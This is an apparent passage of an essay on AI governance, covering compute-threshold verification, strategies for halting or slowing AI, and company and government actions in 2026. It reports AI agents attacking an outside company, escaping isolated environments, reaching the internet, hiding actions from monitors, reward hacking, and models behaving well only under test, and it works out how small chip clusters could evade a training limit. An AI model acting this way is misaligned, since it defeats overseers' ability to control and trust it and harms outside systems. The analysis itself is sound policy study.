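Yudkowsky's warning that history books favour successful movements applies to Grace's list, and even more to AI Impacts, which deliberately looks for successes. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three cases that it has investigated and eleven plausible ones that it has not. If all 14 are real, the success rate would be 70% out of 20 attempts at restraint, but 1.4% out of 1,000. Nobody has counted the attempts, so such a list can show that restraint sometimes works, but not how often.

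There is also a bias towards undercounting restraint, because abandoned technologies are easily forgotten. Most people know about nuclear missiles, but few remember that engineers once planned to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. A technology that a funder rejected, or that a scientist decided not to pursue, may leave no record.

Secrecy can make restraint look more successful than it was. A historian writing in 1985 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because proof of Soviet cheating had not yet come out. Nobody can calculate how far these biases cancel out. The most useful cases are therefore those where historians know who wanted the technology and what held them back, as with nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA.

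### How far AI resembles these cases

Commercial demand for AI is far stronger than it was for gene cloning in 1974. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest had become so important. The race for insulin supports his view. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

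Scientific norms may restrain AI less than they restrained other fields. Climate scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering for years, but after the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Taboos are easiest to establish early, and AI is well past that stage, with many people having built careers on it. A regulator with the power to refuse permission might be more reliable. AI Impacts notes that regulators tend to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

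Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until opposition and regulation from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants, leaving companies fewer chances to learn from building them. Limits on selling AI could similarly slow its development by depriving companies of revenue and experience. But a company could still train a dangerous system without selling it, so AI Impacts is unsure how much such limits would help.

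A larger difference is how much failure people can tolerate. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. People cheated or refused to cooperate in all four historical cases without causing a global catastrophe. If the single-defector premise is right, and one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, regulation as good as that of nuclear power would be inadequate. The record is much more encouraging if several developers would each have to make serious mistakes, or if the aim is to gain ten years for research.

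Training a leading AI model resembles developing nuclear technology, because it takes a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. Once the model is trained, anyone who obtains it can copy it, much as someone with a small sample of bacteria can grow more. Controls are therefore likely to work best when applied to the chips and the training.

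### Checking limits on computing power

Inspectors would have to verify where AI computing power is and that known chips are not being used for a large training run, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as separate problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and draws on IAEA practice, in which inspectors check that a country's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness matters because, as Iraq showed, inspectors can confirm everything a country declares and miss what it leaves out. Correctness may be harder to check for AI than for nuclear plants because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine.

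An agreement must also specify how much computing power matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a "compute threshold", an amount above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must check all computing power above it. The threshold can be a total number of calculations or a number per second. The choice makes a big difference because a small group of chips can reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

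Take a limit of 10^26 calculations, the figure in the 2023 US order. Assume that each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, which is roughly realistic for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The number of chips needed to reach the limit is then:

| Length of the training run | Chips needed | Chips needed if better algorithms do the same work with a tenth of the calculations |
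|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 790 |
| 5 years | 1,600 | 160 |

With cooling, 29,000 of these chips would use about 40 megawatts, as much electricity as some 30,000 American homes, which inspectors could hardly miss. But 1,600 chips would need only about 2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could plausibly use. A secret run lasting five years would be pointless today, because competitors would be far ahead by the time it finished, but during a worldwide pause it might put the cheater in the lead. The final column shows why a fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improve.

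*How to Catch a GPU* considers only whether the methods are technically feasible for specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Problems of this kind did most to keep inspectors out of Soviet laboratories, and better tracking technology would not have let them in.

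Speed matters more for AI than it did for weapons. The Soviet programme violated the treaty for over 14 years before the first major defection, whereas a large training run can finish within months. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could check its account of the uranium. If inspectors discovered a secret AI model a year after its training ended, they could delete the copies they found but could not be sure they had found them all. Monitoring would therefore have to be continuous, and insiders could help. A defector did more than any inspector to expose the Soviet programme, and the breach in San Francisco came to light through rumours. A data centre with thousands of chips needs engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report a secret run before it finished if they had a safe way to do so.

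## The strategies that follow from each view

Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI only if governments want one, and whether governments should want one depends on what AI is likely to do. People who disagree about this recommend different plans, each with its own theory of change, an account of how some action would lead to the intended result.

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the possibilities by asking how humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

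- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would produce one.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Disaster happens only if all four fail, so

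P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o),

where t, c, a and o are the chances that each one works if those before it in the list have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets a P(doom) of 6.25%, and someone who gives each 10% gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the four chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% and gets 21.6%.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and an overlooked way of surviving would lower the total risk. Replying to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted a fifth possibility, that aligned AI systems might keep misaligned ones in check. The formula is more useful for comparing plans than for estimating the risk. If the alignment fan could raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall to 17.3%, whereas raising the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% would lower it only to 18.9%. Someone this hopeful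 about alignment should work on it unless progress towards a ban is much easier.

### Aligning the first system

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. MIRI dates its shift to alignment to about 2003, after Yudkowsky had concluded that this assumption was wrong. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. They hoped instead for an AI whose good motives would last as it improved itself. They argued that such an AI should refuse to change its motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want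 to kill people. Their list of useful research also included ways to cooperate internationally and to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

But one safe AI would not be enough. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that care nothing about people and leave Earth without harming anyone. The companies that built them would then go back to building systems they could use. So a group with the first aligned AI would still have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

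Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single decisive action that achieves this. His usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the world's AI chips. He uses this example because it is unrealistic, and means it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that nobody was on course to manage this. *Summary of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"* explains that he thinks an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to perform a pivotal act, while one that is strong enough is very hard to align. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure could kill everybody. Yet he did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed would defeat scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries.

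Earlier in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had objected that planning pivotal acts does harm even if nobody carries one out. If a company intends to disable its rivals' computers, the rivals have a reason to distrust it, work in secret and try to finish first. The company's own staff may also worry about who will hold so much power. Critch preferred to pursue the same outcome through many institutions, for example by showing governments convincing evidence of the danger and giving them the technology to police it.

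Grace's game supports his argument. When building carries an even chance of disaster, neither player has a reason to build if each trusts the other to hold back. But a player who expects the other to attempt a pivotal act cannot have that trust.

Someone who is sure that a rival will otherwise destroy the world may think the distrust is justified. But they would have to be right about the rival and about their own AI, which they could not safely test on anything comparable. A group that melted other people's chips would also in effect be governing the world, so the nearest government would have strong reason to arrest its members or seize their AI before they could act.

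### Halting development

By December 2020 MIRI had lost faith in its main research programme, begun in 2017, which its leader, Nate Soares, wrote had "largely failed". In January 2024 his successor, Malo Bourgon, wrote in MIRI's strategy update that policy and public communication now came first. He had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would act.

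The public's reaction in 2023 had surprised Bourgon. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he expected every other plan he knew of to do worse.

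In its communications strategy, published that May, MIRI predicted that policymakers would pass and enforce strong laws if they truly understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. If they did not, it expected the usual bargaining to turn every bill into an ineffective compromise. MIRI therefore chose to state its view bluntly, even if it received fewer invitations as a result. It also made a smaller request, for an "off switch". Governments would prepare the legal and technical means to halt AI development in case they later decided to do so.

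In a note to the January update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that in the longer run MIRI would achieve more through research, such as work on safety standards, than through appeals to the public.

MIRI nevertheless changed a great deal. A member of its communications team said it had a new Technical Governance Team and was doing much less alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. That November the governance team published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. Members would also register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier table, 16 of these chips would need about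 five years to reach the training limit. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The team admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

This history is strong evidence that the optimiser picture doesn't make politics futile. Between 2010 and 2024 MIRI hardly changed its view of what a misaligned superintelligence would do, but it did change its estimates of how soon researchers could solve alignment and how governments might respond. As it lost hope in alignment, it began lobbying, rather than giving up as we would expect if the picture ruled out politics.

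MIRI does still think that the kind of politics that produces modest rules through compromise is close to useless. That is too dismissive if modest rules can delay a catastrophe. In the earlier example, cutting the number of dangerous projects from ten to two greatly improved the chance of a safe decade.

Some critics think a treaty is the wrong goal. An article in Persuasion replying to the campaigner Andrea Miotti calls such proposals "unrealistic and ineffectual". The writer would rather have governments set clear standards and develop the expertise to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems, as they did with aviation and nuclear energy.

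Most of the article, however, is about the growth claim. The writer says that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than a measurable quantity, that computers have long helped translate and improve programs, and that almost all improvement processes level off. If this is right, a treaty is unnecessary, though it might still be workable.

The writer has a better argument about what people would lose under a ban. An AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might also help others design a vaccine, so a ban could remove a defence against other disasters. MIRI agrees that never building superhuman AI would be tragic, and its draft would leave today's safe uses alone. But people would still lose whatever later systems could have done for them while the ban lasted. That loss is serious if the danger is small, but minor if the danger is anywhere near as large as MIRI thinks.

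In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the pseudonymous blogger segyges adds that campaigning for a ban can make it harder to win more useful measures, such as safety evaluations and rules about when companies may release a model. It could, but a radical demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable.

### Accidents, unemployment and the route to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think humanity might come to agree on a ban through careful reflection, persuasion by AI systems that do not want more capable successors, or accidents. To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be big enough to frighten people, clearly caused by an AI, and hard to dismiss as a fault that engineers could fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or the machines that cause air pollution, which kills about seven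 million.

If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing them makes a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose preventing accidents cuts the alignment fan's chance of a ban from 20% to 10%. Under the formula for P(doom), it must also raise the chance of alignment from 50% to about 56% to keep P(doom) the same. Someone who relies on accidents to bring about a ban may therefore prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards to a licensing system that stops accidents beforehand.

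Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, take the idea much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. It will help her to climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

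1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a seemingly absurd conclusion, and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

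An optimist could deny the first premise by arguing that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no such precision. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes be ahead, and those moments become more harmful as AI grows stronger. They make much the same reply to anyone who hopes to limit the damage from failures rather than prevent them.

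A better reply comes from their own example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times larger, but it is obviously right because 2,000 fewer people die. The total harm matters, not the size of the first failure. So the argument against safety work succeeds only if an early failure makes later ones less likely or less severe.

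An early failure might frighten people into stopping AI development permanently. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves call it somewhat naive to expect one bad accident to end development for ever. If a bad accident would not end it, a mild one is even less likely to, so there is little to gain from letting early accidents happen.

The comparison with chalk fits some safety work, since techniques that make AI better behaved have also made it easier to sell, but it does not fit a ban. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the example is a very poor match for Yudkowsky's proposals, because he and others mainly argue for a halt, which in the story would mean getting the climber down.

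In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that humanity may need a ban, but they do not think campaigners should rely on accidents to get one. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. There might also be no warning, because a misaligned AI could behave well until it was too strong to stop. And campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be very convincing when they use it to argue for a ban.

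Sterri and Skjelbred would use unemployment to build support for a worldwide ban, which would also protect people from extinction. They argue that if AI takes jobs quickly, workers in many countries will see it as a common threat. Trade unions, and businesses that also stand to lose, will then demand limits, and governments will agree to the ban. Slow job losses would not have this effect, because governments could offer small concessions and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might at first support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects.

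Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence on Chinese policy, and AI becomes harder to remove as an economy grows more dependent on it.

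Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make global cooperation less likely. Their plan also depends on some campaigners speeding up automation while others organise its victims, and it would fail if the victims found out. Cappelen and colleagues stress that they proposed only putting more effort into turning an accident into effective policy, not causing one. A plan to prepare for both accidents and unemployment without encouraging either is more modest and easier to defend.

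### Preparing for several futures

In 2020, the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a theory of how research on AI governance can make a difference, centred on preparation. He argued that sooner or later a few people, perhaps AI researchers, chief executives, generals or diplomats, will make decisions that matter enormously. Research helps if it gives them something they can use at that moment, such as a technical solution, a shared understanding of the risk or an adviser they trust. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from benefits of this kind other than the findings themselves.

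He wanted a broad range of work because he thought nobody could be sure what form the danger would take. A single superintelligence might escape control, a population of AI systems might gradually displace people, or AI might transform society as electricity did. The combustion engine, for example, led to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, but it is hard to blame any one person for these. If the danger is a single superintelligence, it makes sense to concentrate on the few organisations that might build it. If AI is more like the combustion engine, governments also need people who understand trade, labour markets and nuclear strategy.

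Dafoe's main historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for such control. But the 1946 negotiations depended on many things that no one could have planned for, including quarrels over Eastern Europe and the choice of Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Dafoe thinks Baruch distorted it. He concludes that a detailed plan written years in advance is almost bound to fail, but that people learn a great deal by writing one. By this standard, MIRI's draft agreement could be valuable even if no country signs it.

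This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but its success is hard to measure, because almost any research adds to somebody's expertise. Training experts and earning politicians' trust also takes time, so if dangerous AI is only a few years away, many of the experts will be ready too late. Advisers who do earn a minister's trust will still need something definite to recommend.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

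The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the optimiser picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but that this will take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They expect companies to trust AI with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.

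If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to correct mistakes, and governments should aim for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, an AI asked to write a friendly message often lacks the information to detect that the message is part of a fraud, so better email filters may help more than training the AI to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and a failure at one company could affect everyone who depended on it.

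The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view's forecast that people will hand over power only gradually. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they attacked an outside company, so the slow adoption of AI by other businesses offered no protection. However, ordinary failures of isolation and monitoring were part of the cause, which supports the view's call for better security.

Oversight would use many of the same tools against much more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues object that human supervisors, shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI can all fail, and they expect developers to respond to any success in controlling AI by building something stronger. They also argue that small risks add up over the thousands of years they have in mind. To keep the total risk below 10% over 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 9,500. These are good reasons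 not to rely on oversight for ever. Over 20 years, though, a yearly risk of about 1 in 190 would meet the same 10% limit, so oversight could still be useful while people look for something better.

### What laws and research need from each other

| Strategy | Belief it needs | What would defeat it | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align the first system and use it to stop the rest | One careful group can align a very powerful AI before a careless group builds one | Alignment takes too long, or rivals learn of the plan and race | Not to interfere with the group or seize its AI |
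| Halt development by treaty | Superhuman AI would be deadly, and builders need chips that states can track | A major power refuses, or training becomes cheap enough to hide | To ban large training runs, monitor chips and punish cheating |
| Use accidents or unemployment to win a ban | Serious but survivable harm will come first, and people will blame AI for it | There is no warning, or small fixes satisfy the public | To make developers liable for damage, and to agree on a ban after a crisis |
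| Build expertise and institutions | Nobody can predict the danger, but good advice will improve the decisions | The danger arrives too soon, or leaders ignore the advice | To fund research, hire experts and keep talking to rival states |
| Rely on resilience and ordinary regulation | AI spreads slowly, and people control how much power it has | An AI does irreversible harm before defences improve | To set standards, collect reports of incidents and strengthen defences |
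| Detect and disable misaligned AI | Dangerous systems reveal themselves while people can still stop them | An AI hides its aims, or small risks add up | To require monitoring and a reliable means of shutdown |

Few of these strategies can succeed through technical or political work alone. A law against dangerous AI needs a way to tell which systems are dangerous. Computing power is only a rough guide, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. Tests of behaviour could be more accurate, but a regulator might license a dangerous model until researchers can tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

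Governments would also need tests to know when to end a ban, and MIRI admits that regulators may find it difficult to decide when that is safe. Soares has suggested that researchers work on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains instead, partly because it would be much clearer whether they had succeeded.

Technical research, in turn, needs policy to give it more time. Bourgon doubted that alignment research would succeed otherwise, and no laboratory can give itself Yudkowsky's 100 years while its rivals keep building. A ban could help without lasting thousands of years. In the alignment fan's case, a temporary ban that raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% would reduce the risk more than a ten-point increase in the chance of a permanent ban would.

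The extra time might not need to be long. A reader of MIRI's update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried truly original approaches to alignment. The reader also pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for an ether that did not exist, until Einstein made the ether unnecessary within a year. This is a reason to fund more people with unusual ideas, but nobody can schedule such a discovery, and a government that secured ten extra years might not get one.

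Laws can also make companies use what researchers discover. If a safety technique makes an AI slower or more expensive, competing companies will keep using it only if a rule applies to all of them, as with the fish farmers' filter.

A badly written law could instead stop the research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban won by workers might stigmatise or even prohibit alignment research, because people would fear that it leads to the systems that take their jobs. Lawmakers could try to allow alignment research while banning work on AI capabilities, but some techniques advance both. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind that was rated highly. This technique was designed to make AI do what people want, but it also helped make chatbots a successful product.

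## What governments and companies have done since 2023

Most of these strategies fail if governments won't act or companies won't accept any delay. Governments and companies have both done a good deal about AI since 2023, but if the futility claim is right, none of it should have made much difference. An action counts against the claim if it slowed the building of dangerous systems or made companies build them differently. The reason for the action also matters, because a campaign based on argument is a poor plan if only accidents change behaviour, and a company that acts out of commercial interest will probably stop when its interest changes.

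### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies later trained more powerful models. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, but no major AI power has adopted the prohibition.

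The 2023 letters may have had more effect on governments. By that November, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes, and the US president had issued the order that placed duties on developers of very large models. But ChatGPT had reached a huge audience just before the letters appeared, so politicians might have acted anyway. Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

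*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter was unusual because its signatories worked for the companies building the systems they were worried about. It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

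The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supports the request and reads it as preparation for coordinating later. A researcher could therefore sign it and keep training larger models without inconsistency. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter is weaker evidence that employees were pressuring their employers. A leading company could gain from a slowdown that binds its competitors, though that doesn't prove it was OpenAI's motive.

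Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if they all slowed down together, but any company that slowed down alone would risk losing. Whether this is the right game depends on how dangerous the companies think AI is. In Grace's game, which counts extinction as a loss of 100 units, no player gains by building while the others hold back once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. His figure is for AI in general rather than one project, and the game's payoffs are invented. But in this game, someone with beliefs like his has no reason to build if the others can prove that they have stopped. The tools that the signatories want could help provide that proof.

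Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators even if nobody else did. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the essay as a call for a global slowdown and adds that Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world. The only firm commitment was to accept evaluators, who would let outsiders see more of what the companies do but would not in themselves slow anything down.

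Amodei had already published an essay on AI policy in June, alongside an Anthropic legislative proposal on testing frontier models. That month, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By September, far more people were listening. Prospect traces the sudden interest to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given the same warning in 2014. If the argument was at least 12 years old, its content can't explain why politicians reacted when they did. The summer's incidents are a likelier explanation, along with the warnings now coming from people inside the companies. The older argument may still have helped, because someone who had never heard of AI escaping control might have treated the incidents as ordinary hacking.

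Argument can change individual minds. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama once doubted that AI was an existential danger and later explained in print why he had come to take the idea seriously. But he holds no public office, and his change of mind alone does not slow AI development.

### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For OpenAI's September pause, it uses The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. "RL" is reinforcement learning, and an "environment" is a practice task that scores what the model does.

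| Company and time | What it interrupted | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training of Mythos Preview, which it rolled back to an earlier version | Lost three days of training | The model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
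| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically good at hacking |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet through a configuration error |

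The pauses were partial. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by the end of August. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days. Giving alignment researchers ten more years would require a slowdown well over a hundred times as long.

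The changes that outlasted the pauses may matter more. Since the attack, OpenAI has started requiring monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring software raises a top-priority alert and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that goes into running the models it covers, an expense that a less careful competitor could avoid.

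Anthropic has built software that tries to stop agents from escaping tests. It also asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks often look for ways round the rules. These measures change how companies build and test dangerous systems, but do not prevent anyone from building them.

It is hard to know how much the new measures improve safety. OpenAI's August changes did not prevent the September incident. Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research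 had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The incidents clearly helped cause the summer pauses, since both companies cite them. But OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its other reason, the evidence about Astra, rested partly on earlier arguments about risk. OpenAI had already defined the level of hacking ability it would treat as critical in its Preparedness Framework, which exists to deal with catastrophic risks that people had been arguing about for years. Anthropic took its February and April measures before the summer's incidents, in response to problems that its own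 staff and software had found.

Self-interest was probably also a motive. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nobody outside the companies can establish how much each motive contributed.

*Pacing the Frontier* said that no single laboratory could slow down alone without losing too much to its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down briefly, and OpenAI says that securing its systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So competition does not rule out every sacrifice. But the two companies slowed down at around the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other. They also resumed most of the work once they had improved their security, before anyone had solved alignment.

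Anthropic's formal policy is better evidence for the pessimists. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if competitors continued. Competition is the obvious explanation, but the motive is harder to establish. Anthropic may only have wanted to keep its customers, or it may have sincerely believed that pausing alone would help less careful rivals. Either way, a long pause by one company now looks unlikely. Anthropic says it instead wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the whole industry.

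### What governments can enforce

In 2026, the US government did more than any open letter to hold back particular AI products. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Axios traces the government's new role as gatekeeper to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software.

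An administration that dislikes regulation restricted the products of two leading companies within months of learning about a specific danger, which is evidence against the view that governments are powerless. However, the restrictions limited who could use the models and did not stop the companies from training them. The administration seems to have acted out of concern about hacking and national security, which does not require belief in an unbounded optimiser.

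Such controls are also not open to the distraction argument, because models that can already find security flaws are worth controlling whether or not the fear of extinction is justified. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, repeats that argument in Prospect.

The United States also limits the computing power available to Chinese developers. In November it tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China is probably many years behind in making such chips itself, though he has an interest in saying that his government's policy works. The restrictions may slow some developers, but they are largely meant to preserve the American lead,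 so they could leave the total danger unchanged if American companies use the time to build faster. Still, they are evidence that a government will police computing power when it wants to, as any treaty on large training runs would require.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

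Four months is too short to judge how well the Commission will use these powers. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it gives the Commission less power over a dangerous system that a company uses only in its own laboratory abroad. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters, but legislators developed many of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. It isn't possible to tell how much the warnings of 2023 contributed.

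New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027. Companies may already be preparing for it, but it does not bind them yet. Neither law sets a maximum size for a training run. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that members of Congress were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which would have no legal force unless enacted.

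### The White House accord

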